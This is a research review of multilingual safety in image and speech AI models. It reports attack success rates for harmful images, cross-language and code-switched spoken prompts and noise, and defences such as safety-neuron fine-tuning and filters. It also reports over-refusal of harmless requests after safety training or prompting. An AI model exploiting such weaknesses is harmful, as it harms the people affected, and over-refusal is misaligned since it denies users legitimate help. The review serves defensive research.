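The Qwen models became much safer overall across three generations. From Qwen2-VL to Qwen3-VL, the attack success rate for harmful text fell from 67.8% to 23.8% in English and Chinese, and from 70.3% to 35.7% in the other languages. Because the rate fell more in English and Chinese, the gap between the two groups grew from 2.5 points with Qwen2-VL to 7.0 with Qwen2.5-VL and 11.9 with Qwen3-VL. With Qwen-Guard as the judge, the gap grew from 3.8 to 12.7 points.

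Larger models within a generation were also safer. The rate for Qwen2.5-VL was 55% with 3 billion parameters and 38% with 7 billion, and in all three generations the relative improvement was greater in English and Chinese. But the growth in the gap from 2.5 to 11.9 points is weak evidence that size alone widens it, because the generations differ in training as well as size.

For harmful images, English and Chinese were 7.7 points less safe than the other languages with Qwen2-VL and 0.4 points less safe with Qwen2.5-VL, but 3.5 points safer with Qwen3-VL. This reversal fits the comprehension explanation. As models learn to read images in more languages, misreading protects them less, and the lack of refusal training in those languages leads to more unsafe responses.

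Three stronger models had a similar gap for harmful text. Gemini-3 gave unsafe answers to 14.7% of these requests in English and Chinese and 28.1% in the other languages. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the rates were 14.3% and 34.7%. With harmful images, all three models gave unsafe answers slightly more often in English and Chinese, but Gemini's gap was two points. Judging from the published rates, the sample was probably about 150 requests per language for each kind of harm, so a two-point gap could easily be due to chance.

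Changing the prompt did little to help. When Gemini-3 checked its own answers and withheld those it considered harmful, its overall attack success rate fell from 19.7% to 16.7% in English and Chinese and from 25.3% to 19.7% in the other languages. Adding a published defensive suffix to the prompt raised Qwen3-VL's attack success rate by more than half.

### Finding neurons that respond to both kinds of harm

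Further training may work better than prompting, but safe responses to image-text pairs are scarce in most languages. In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) try to address this shortage by training on English responses and updating only the parts of a model that respond to harm in several languages.

Those parts are neurons in the feed-forward network, a component of every layer. For each input, a neuron produces a number called its activation. The layer multiplies that number by a vector specific to the neuron and adds the result to the hidden state. A neuron can therefore have a large effect because its activation is high or its vector is long.

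The method begins with three kinds of input in six languages (Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese and Spanish): a harmful image with harmless text, harmful text with a harmless image, and a pair in which both are harmless. For each neuron j and each set of inputs X, it calculates

a_j(X) = average absolute activation of neuron j over X

score_j(X) = ‖a_j(X) × d_j‖ / Σ_k ‖a_k(X) × d_k‖

Here d_j is the neuron's vector, and the sum runs over all neurons in the layer. A neuron with an average activation of 0.5 and a vector of length 4 contributes 2, while one with an average activation of 3 and a vector of length 0.2 contributes 0.6, so the less active neuron gets the higher score.

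In each layer, the method keeps the 10% of neurons with the highest scores for each kind of input. Many of these are simply important for understanding images and text. To remove such general-purpose neurons, it subtracts the ones that also score highly on harmless inputs:

ImageSafety = Top(harmful image) \ Top(harmless)

TextSafety = Top(harmful text) \ Top(harmless)

The backslash means "without". Two intersections follow. One keeps the neurons that respond to both kinds of harm within a language, and the other compares the result with English:

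Shared(language) = ImageSafety ∩ TextSafety

Final = union, over the five other languages, of [ Shared(English) ∩ Shared(language) ]

An invented layer with numbered neurons and only three languages shows the effect:

| | English | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top for harmful images | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 | 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 | 2, 5, 7, 8, 11 |
| Top for harmful text | 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 | 1, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2, 6, 7, 8, 12 |
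| Top for harmless inputs | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| Shared by images and text | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4 | 2, 7 |

English shares neuron 1 with French and neuron 2 with Japanese, so the final set is {1, 2}, even though no neuron is common to all three languages. The last step is a union, so the set includes any neuron that English shares with at least one other language.

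Shi and colleagues chose the union because the intersection of all languages would shrink with each added language and might leave too few neurons to train. The choice is sensible, but it makes the "anchor" in the paper's title less universal than it sounds. A neuron that English shares with German may play no part in how the model handles harmful requests in Japanese. Counting the neurons that all six languages share would show how far the model relies on a common mechanism.

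### Training them on English examples

The training changes only the weights that feed the selected neurons. It uses a form of LoRA:

W_new = W + (M ⊙ B) A

W holds the model's original weights, which stay frozen, and A and B are the small matrices that LoRA adds and trains. M is the mask, with a row of ones for each selected neuron and a row of zeros for every other. ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, so a row of zeros cancels any change to that neuron. Only about 0.03% of the model's parameters can change.

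The rest is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with an image and an English request as the prompt and a safe response as the target:

loss = −Σ log p(next token | image, English request, earlier tokens)

The dataset has 983 examples per language for finding neurons and for training, so the English training set is small. The method still needs harmful examples in the five other languages to find the neurons, but nobody has to write responses to those examples.

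A short calculation shows when English training should help another language. Let g_English and g_other be the gradients of the safety loss in the two languages, meaning the directions in which the trained weights would raise that loss fastest. A small training step of size η on English changes the loss in the other language by approximately

change = −η × (g_English · g_other)

If the gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and English training lowers the loss in both languages. If they are at right angles, English training has almost no effect on the other language. Choosing neurons that respond to harm in both languages is an attempt to make the gradients similar. The paper's theoretical analysis assumes that the languages share such a direction, so only experiments can show whether the assumption holds.

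### Results in familiar and unseen languages

Shi and colleagues tested three models with 252 harmful images and 256 harmful texts, each paired with harmless content, in every language. Arabic, Finnish, Norwegian and Russian were absent both from the training and from the harmful examples used to find the neurons. The comparison method is MLC, which Bu and colleagues designed to make a model represent translations of a prompt alike. These are average attack success rates in per cent, with Qwen-Guard as the judge:

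| Model and languages | Image harm, before | MLC | Safety neurons | Text harm, before | MLC | Safety neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, six probed | 29.83 | 10.58 | 6.09 | 26.82 | 10.55 | 5.73 |
| Gemma-3-4B, four unseen | 30.46 | 5.36 | 3.17 | 33.01 | 8.89 | 5.47 |
| Llama-3.2-11B, six probed | 24.01 | 14.09 | 5.89 | 14.65 | 4.95 | 2.80 |
| Llama-3.2-11B, four unseen | 23.02 | 14.39 | 5.46 | 18.56 | 9.67 | 3.03 |
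| Qwen3-VL-8B, six probed | 27.71 | 17.20 | 8.07 | 18.43 | 10.09 | 5.86 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, four unseen | 35.22 | 24.11 | 12.99 | 21.29 | 14.55 | 8.50 |

In the probed languages, training the safety neurons lowered Qwen's rate from 27.71% to 8.07% for harmful images and from 18.43% to 5.86% for harmful text. The relative reduction was almost as large in the unseen languages, which is good evidence that the English training transferred to them.

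MLC's results are also encouraging because it reduced failures with images in all three models, although it was designed for text. It used training data in all six probed languages, while the safety neurons used only English. In English, MLC did better in four of the six comparisons. For example, Gemma's failure rate on harmful English text was 4.3% with MLC and 12.5% with the safety neurons. The advantage of the newer safety-neuron method is therefore in carrying safety from English to other languages.

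A few cases did not improve, though the averages don't show this. For harmful images in Norwegian, Llama's rate of unsafe answers rose from 9.5% to 11.1% (from 24 answers to 28), which could be chance. MLC reduced the number to 16. For harmful text in French, Llama's unsafe answers rose from 5 to 10.

The evidence for low-resource languages is weak. On MultiJail's text prompts, the training reduced Qwen's failures in Bengali from one in 315 prompts to zero, and in Javanese from 18 to 15. The method did reduce the failure rate on two other sets of harmful images, from 7.2% to 0.6% and from 4.2% to 0.4%.

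### How much the choice of neurons matters

To separate the effect of the chosen neurons from the effect of English safety training in general, Shi and colleagues also trained an equal number of random neurons in each layer. They trained all the parameters and an ordinary LoRA version too. Each cell gives the attack success rates for harmful images and harmful text, averaged over all ten languages:

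| What the English training changed | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.1 / 29.3 | 23.6 / 16.2 | 30.7 / 19.6 |
| All parameters | 8.1 / 6.9 | 13.5 / 7.1 | 17.7 / 9.3 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 11.4 / 10.7 | 11.6 / 6.1 | 14.8 / 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 17.7 / 14.5 | 12.4 / 9.0 | 19.3 / 12.4 |
| Shared safety neurons | 4.9 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 10.0 / 6.9 |

Training random neurons produced between 49% and 63% of the improvement that training the safety neurons did. For Qwen on harmful images, the share was (30.7 − 19.3) / (30.7 − 10.0) = 55%. So about half the benefit comes from training on English refusals, regardless of which neurons are trained, and the rest comes from the choice of neurons.

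The comparison with full training is less convincing. All the methods used matched settings, but a learning rate that suits training 0.03% of the parameters may be far too high for training all of them. Full training also lowered Gemma's score on multilingual maths from 56.8% to 46.3%, which may be a sign that the training went badly. Full training might do better if tuned separately.

An earlier study, *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, April 2026), trained safety neurons on examples in all ten languages. Qwen's rates fell to 6.2% for harmful images and 5.5% for harmful text. Training random neurons instead lowered the rates to 7.7% and 7.3%, which is 94% and 87% of the improvement, so the choice of neurons mattered little when the data covered every language. It mattered more with English data only,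 when random neurons achieved just over half as much improvement as the selected ones. This supports the idea that the selected neurons help English training carry over to other languages.

The April study also trained Qwen with ordinary LoRA on all ten languages, which gave rates of 7.2% for harmful images and 6.9% for harmful text. The English-only method did not require developers to provide safe responses in the other nine languages. Its rate was about three points worse for harmful images, at 10.0%, and the same for harmful text, apparently on the same test.

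Switching neurons off gives stronger evidence that they matter to refusal. In the July study, switching off Qwen's shared safety neurons raised the attack success rate from 30.7% to 50.4% for harmful images and from 19.6% to 51.0% for harmful text. Switching off random neurons changed the rates by less than three percentage points. Scores on general image questions and multilingual maths hardly changed in either case. Qwen's existing refusals therefore depend on these neurons, though the training results show that other neurons can be trained to produce refusals too.

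### Safety transfer between images and text

If a model recognises harm in images and text through the same neurons, training against one kind of harm should also help with the other. The April study found that, within a language, 70% to 80% of the safety neurons were the same for images and text. The overlap between languages was smaller, at 55% to 60% among French, German and Spanish and 30% to 40% between Chinese and the European languages.

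Shi and colleagues then tested whether the neurons they had found with harmful text also worked against harmful images, and vice versa. Neurons found with text reduced attacks with harmful images by 45% on average, and neurons found with images reduced attacks with harmful text by 60%. The researchers infer that image requests involve more complex cues, so the neurons that respond to them are more widely useful.

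These results show some transfer, but not how much of it depends on the overlap. Random neurons nearly matched the selected ones in the same study, so the transfer test also needs a random group. Every example also contains both an image and text, so the test doesn't fully separate the two. A stricter test would be to train a model on text-only refusals and then measure how it responds to harmful images.

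Both safety and weaknesses transfer between languages. Malik and colleagues found that images altered to make a model fail in one language usually made it fail in others.

### Refusals of harmless requests

The July method made Gemma refuse more harmless requests. Out of 218 ordinary questions about images, Gemma refused 4 (1.8%) before the training and 20 (9.2%) afterwards. Full training and LoRA caused similar rises, to 19 and 16. Qwen's refusals fell from 15 to 14. On a separate set of 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, Qwen's refusals rose from none to 4.

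The selected neurons therefore don't prevent over-refusal in every model, even though the method removes neurons that respond strongly to harmless inputs. Gemma's 16 additional refusals are a problem for users, because these questions don't even sound dangerous.

The July study doesn't report refusals of harmless requests by language. Its multilingual maths scores stayed about the same for Gemma and rose for Qwen, which rules out widespread refusal of school problems but is weak evidence about refusals of sensitive questions in Arabic or Finnish. *Lingua-SafetyBench* has a better test, for which Shi and colleagues translated two sets of harmless but alarming requests into all ten languages and added matching images. The untrained models refused 1.9% of these requests in English and Chinese and 2.8% in the other languages. Running the same test after the safety training would show whether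 that gap had grown.

### Mixed, romanised and misspelt text

Neither the benchmark nor the July method covers mixed-language prompts, romanised text or misspellings. The questions are translations in standard spelling, and people checked that the phrases in the images were readable. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (2025), a survey of language technology for mixed-language text and speech, lists both safety and visual processing as underexplored.

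Malik and colleagues ran the nearest test of mixing, pairing questions in one language with images containing harmful text in another. Qwen3-VL gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 16% of these requests, depending on the language pair. But the question and the image text were each in a single language and its usual script. The mixed prompts in *Going PLACES* and the phonetically spelt ones in the Hindi-English study were requests to generate images, not questions about them.

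The safety-neuron results therefore may not hold when someone photographs a medicine packet and asks about it in romanised Hindi with typing errors. English training would help only if that message activated many of the same neurons as an English one. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because phonetically spelt prompts in Llama-3-8B resembled their English versions in the middle layers but not in the later ones, and the April study found most of Qwen's safety neurons in the middle-to-late layers. These findings come from different models, so they are only a reason to test this.

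As a simple first test, researchers could use the method to treat romanised Hindi as another language in the formulas, find the neurons that respond to both kinds of harm, and count how many also belong to the English set. A small overlap would suggest that English training is unlikely to carry over to romanised Hindi. If the overlap were large, they would still need to measure how often the model refuses harmful and harmless requests.

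## Spoken prompts that switch language

A spoken prompt has no spelling. "Design" and "dezain" sound the same, and a Hindi sentence sounds the same whether the speaker would type it in Devanagari or Latin letters. Spoken prompts vary instead because of accents, pronunciation, background noise and recognition errors, and speakers can still mix languages.

### From sound to text inside the model

Developers usually build a speech model by attaching a speech component to a text model that has already had safety training. An encoder turns short slices of a recording into vectors, and a connector converts these into the kind of vectors the text model normally receives for tokens. The text model then produces the answer, and no step has to transcribe the recording.

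A speech model forms something like a transcript internally even without writing one out. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, decoded words from the hidden states of two speech models and found more of the spoken words in later layers. Erasing the information that predicted the text reduced both models' accuracy to almost zero on every task, while erasing an equally large random part did far less damage. Recognition errors can therefore occur even without a written transcript. In one example, Ultravox misrecognised "mountie" as "Amante", lost the clue that the question was about Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto.

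In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) found that five speech models' tendency to refuse spoken requests depended mainly on the text model each was built on, and hardly at all on the tested parts of the audio interface. Speech models may therefore also inherit the text model's weaknesses, including less reliable refusal outside English.

### How SpeechJBB tests spoken refusal

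In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested nine speech models with 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on related topics. They translated the English originals into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They then used GPT-4o to combine the versions into mixed prompts for all ten language pairs, with roughly 40% to 60% of the words from each language. Prompts that included English followed the other language's grammar, as in "Kannst du mir a good recipe für Apfelkuchen geben?" (an invented example).

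The speech synthesiser XTTS read every prompt in one voice, using the pronunciation of the language that supplied the grammar. An English word in a German sentence therefore has a German accent. A native or near-native speaker of all five languages checked the prompts and recordings.

Each model received 1,500 harmful recordings: 500 in one language, 400 that mixed English with another language, and 600 that mixed two non-English languages. GPT-4.1 labelled each response as a refusal, a deflection (an off-topic reply) or a harmful answer. A harmful answer was any on-topic reply that gave some help without refusing. Empty replies counted as refusals, so a model that failed to respond would look safe.

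Two people also labelled 180 of the responses, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them 85% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether a response was off topic or harmful. Refusals and harmful responses were confused in only two of 360 comparisons, so the refusal rates are more reliable than the split between off-topic and harmful responses.

### Differences between mixes and between models

The models refused 81.54% of harmful single-language prompts on average, 79.32% of those that mixed English with another language, and 69.76% of those that mixed two other languages. The shares of harmful answers were:

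| Model | One language | Mixed with English | Mixed without English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.7% | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3n | 4.6% | 3.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 5.2% | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o | 6.8% | 7.8% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8.8% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.6% | 24.0% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 4 | 24.2% | 29.8% | 33.0% |
| SALMoNN | 24.8% | 19.5% | 10.7% |
| Voxtral | 46.8% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
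| Average | 16.4% | 17.0% | 20.9% |

Mixing with English raised the average rate of harmful answers by only 0.6 points, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The rate fell in three of the nine models, so Ceccatelli and colleagues overstate the result when they write that mixing consistently makes all models less safe. The rate varies much more between models. Without any switching, Voxtral gave harmful answers to 46.80% of prompts, about 17 times Gemini's rate.

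Mixes without English had a clearer effect, with more harmful answers in every model except SALMoNN. But the single-language average isn't quite the right baseline, because it includes English, which usually had the lowest rate. If the English rate were 10% (an invented figure), the other four languages would average (5 × 16.39 − 10) / 4 = 18.0%. Mixing two of them would then add 2.9 points instead of 4.5, and mixing one of them with English would lower the rate by a point. It would be better to compare each mix with its own two languages, such as German-Italian with German and Italian.

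Adding invented, meaningless words to the prompts lowered average refusal further.

### Failure to understand and failure to refuse

The harmless prompts show how much of this comes from poor understanding, because Ceccatelli and colleagues translated, mixed and recorded them in the same way. The averages over the nine models were:

| Prompts | Harmful: refused | Off topic | Answered | Harmless: refused | Off topic | Answered |
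|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5% | 2.0% | 16.4% | 24.6% | 4.6% | 70.9% |
| Mixed with English | 79.3% | 3.7% | 17.0% | 24.8% | 7.4% | 67.6% |
| Mixed without English | 69.8% | 9.3% | 20.9% | 27.3% | 16.7% | 55.7% |

Off-topic replies to harmless prompts more than tripled, so mixing languages clearly made the prompts harder to understand. That alone should have reduced the number of harmful answers, because a harmful answer has to be on topic. The models gave more harmful answers, so refusal must have weakened too.

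Off-topic replies even hide part of the problem, as they did with Arabizi. Leaving them out gives a rough failure rate for prompts that a model understood:

harmful answers / (harmful answers + refusals)

This rate rises from 16.7% for prompts in one language to 17.7% for mixes that include English and 23.1% for mixes that don't. For Voxtral, it rises from 48% to 57%, although the model's overall share of harmful answers rises by only three percentage points.

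Voxtral mostly fails by not refusing harmful requests. It carried out 96% of the harmless single-language requests, refused 2%, and got 73% of spoken maths questions right. SALMoNN refused 72% of harmful single-language prompts but also 62% of harmless ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. It also transcribed speech very badly. Its lower rate of harmful answers to mixed prompts is therefore poor evidence of safety.

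Ceccatelli and colleagues also tried an instruction telling the models to silently restate unclear or mixed-language requests in English and check what the user meant before answering. Averaged over all the models, harmful answers fell from 18% to 13%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 26% to 59%. GPT-4o's refusals of harmless prompts rose from 11% to 89% while its harmful answers fell by only 1.4 points, so ordinary users would be worse off with this instruction than with no defence.

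### One synthetic voice and many real ones

*LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that synthetic speech tends to be cleaner and more regular than real recordings, with fewer hesitations, interruptions and differences in accent. A bilingual speaker may also pronounce an English word in a German sentence with an English accent, which XTTS did not do. The *SpeechJBB* results therefore show how models respond to one clear voice, and the rates for real speakers could be higher or lower.

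The best check is *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026), which recorded volunteers in the same five languages and tested eight models with harmful requests and stereotypes. The models gave unsafe responses 5.1% of the time in English and 10.0% in the other languages. Voxtral was again the worst, at 21.9%. GPT-realtime-2, a newer commercial model, had a rate of 1.1%, but another 9.9% of its replies were harmless only because it had misunderstood the request.

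*RedVox* supports the findings from synthetic speech about Voxtral's weakness and the gap between English and other languages. It can't confirm the effect of switching languages, because its speakers used one language at a time. They also spoke only the harmful statement or request, and the models received a short follow-up question as text.

Earlier work with synthetic accents had found strong effects, but Savoldi and colleagues used real voices and found little or no statistically significant difference between native and non-native speakers of English in five of the eight models. They also found that attaching silence or background noise to a written harmful request led to more unsafe or borderline responses in most of the open models, much as harmless pictures did in the image tests.

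Such recordings are difficult to collect. Of the 52 researchers who took part, only half allowed their voices to be released, and 61.5% of those surveyed were uncomfortable publishing recordings of themselves saying harmful things. This helps to explain why most studies use synthetic speech. Savoldi and colleagues found that only three of the 38 speech models they reviewed came with a safety evaluation in more than one language, and the difficulty of collecting recordings may be one reason.

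### Transcribing first

A developer can also transcribe speech with a speech recogniser and pass the transcript to a text model or a safety filter. The recogniser normally produces standard spelling, which avoids phonetic spellings and typos. But a transcript of Hindi-English speech still mixes languages, so it poses the same safety problems as a typed mixed-language prompt.

The transcript may also contain errors. For the French recordings in *SpeechJBB*, a recogniser got 7.2% of the words wrong. If errors were spread evenly and independently, a 12-word prompt would have a 59% chance (1 − 0.928¹²) of containing at least one, but the word that makes the request harmful would be wrong only about 7% of the time. Real errors are less evenly spread. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) found that they often affected names and pronouns and would be hard for a human checker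 to spot. Ceccatelli and colleagues measured recognition errors only for single-language recordings, so it is unclear how well a recogniser would handle their mixed-language ones.

Billa made the fairest comparison of the two designs by testing each open speech model against a pipeline that joined a speech recogniser to the same text model. On topic classification, Ultravox and its matched pipeline usually gave the same answers, and when both were wrong they chose the same wrong answer 96% of the time. In loud background chatter, a pipeline lost 0.5 to 4.2 points of accuracy across three tasks, while the speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of those tasks. These tests measured ability, so they don't show which design refuses harmful requests more reliably.

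Synthetic speech may also make pipelines look better than they are. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026), a pipeline's accuracy on facts stated in the recording fell from 100% with synthetic speech to 72.3% with other audio, mainly because it transcribed names wrongly, such as "Monterey" as "Ontario". A direct model can sometimes recover the meaning where a transcript fails, but it also makes its own errors. In an example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), the direct model understood a request but replaced "rap" with "rock".

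There is little direct evidence on refusal. In *VoiceAgentBench*, Jain, Shukla and colleagues (2025) gave pipelines and direct models 736 harmful spoken requests to use software tools, 480 of them in six Indian languages. Pipelines did better on ordinary tasks, but both kinds of system struggled with safety. The two kinds used different text models, and a quality check removed translations that mixed scripts, so the study can't settle which is safer for Hinglish. In *SpeechJBB*, Audio Flamingo 3 transcribed each prompt before answering and still gave harmful answers about a quarter of the time. Transcribing a prompt evidently doesn't prevent harmful answers when the text model that receives it refuses poorly.

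The case for transcription is stronger when a dedicated filter checks the text. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) trained a small filter on English text, some of which had been converted to speech and back to introduce realistic recognition errors. The filter classified content better than the untrained model in all 17 languages tested. But the 16 non-English versions of the test were made with machine translation and synthetic speech, and none of the tests mixed languages.

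A transcript also leaves out gunshots, screams and signs that the speaker is a child, so Kang and colleagues run a second detector on the sound. Transcribing and then filtering also causes a delay. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) puts it at about 250 to 320 milliseconds, which people may notice in a live conversation.

### Safety training for speech models

Some researchers have made speech models refuse more often, but they have hardly tested whether this carries over between languages. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025) fine-tuned three generations of Qwen audio models on a small set of recordings. The models became safer, and over-refusal rose by only 0.88% on average. *SARSteer* (2025) adds a refusal signal to the model's hidden states as it responds, without changing its weights. The signal had to come from text because signals computed from audio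 did not work. This fits Foo and Lee's finding that refusal depends on the inherited text model.

If spoken refusals come from the text model, multilingual training on text might improve them without any recordings of harmful requests. *Granite-speech* (2025) offers limited support for this. It reports that adding speech preserved the text model's refusals, but its tests paired harmful written instructions with audio clips and focused on English. Later training on harmless data can also weaken refusal, as it can in text models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that whether audio or text data weakens it more depends on how the model connects the two.

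Detectors are closer to handling speech and multiple languages together. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) built classifiers on hidden states that are similar across languages, or across text, images and audio. They report gains for multilingual prompts and for audio prompts separately. A detector would need both kinds of similarity at once to handle a spoken request that mixes German and Italian.

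Ceccatelli and colleagues propose safety fine-tuning on mixed-language speech and filters trained on speech in several languages, but they tested neither. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a speech model to refuse in some languages and then tests it on spoken prompts that mix others. Researchers could run a first version with the *SpeechJBB* recordings by training a model on English, French and Spanish text, then testing it on the German-Italian recordings, both harmful and harmless. Bilingual volunteers could record the harmless prompts without the discomfort that the *RedVox* speakers described, and tests on these recordings would at least show whether the trained model still helps people who switch languages as they speak.
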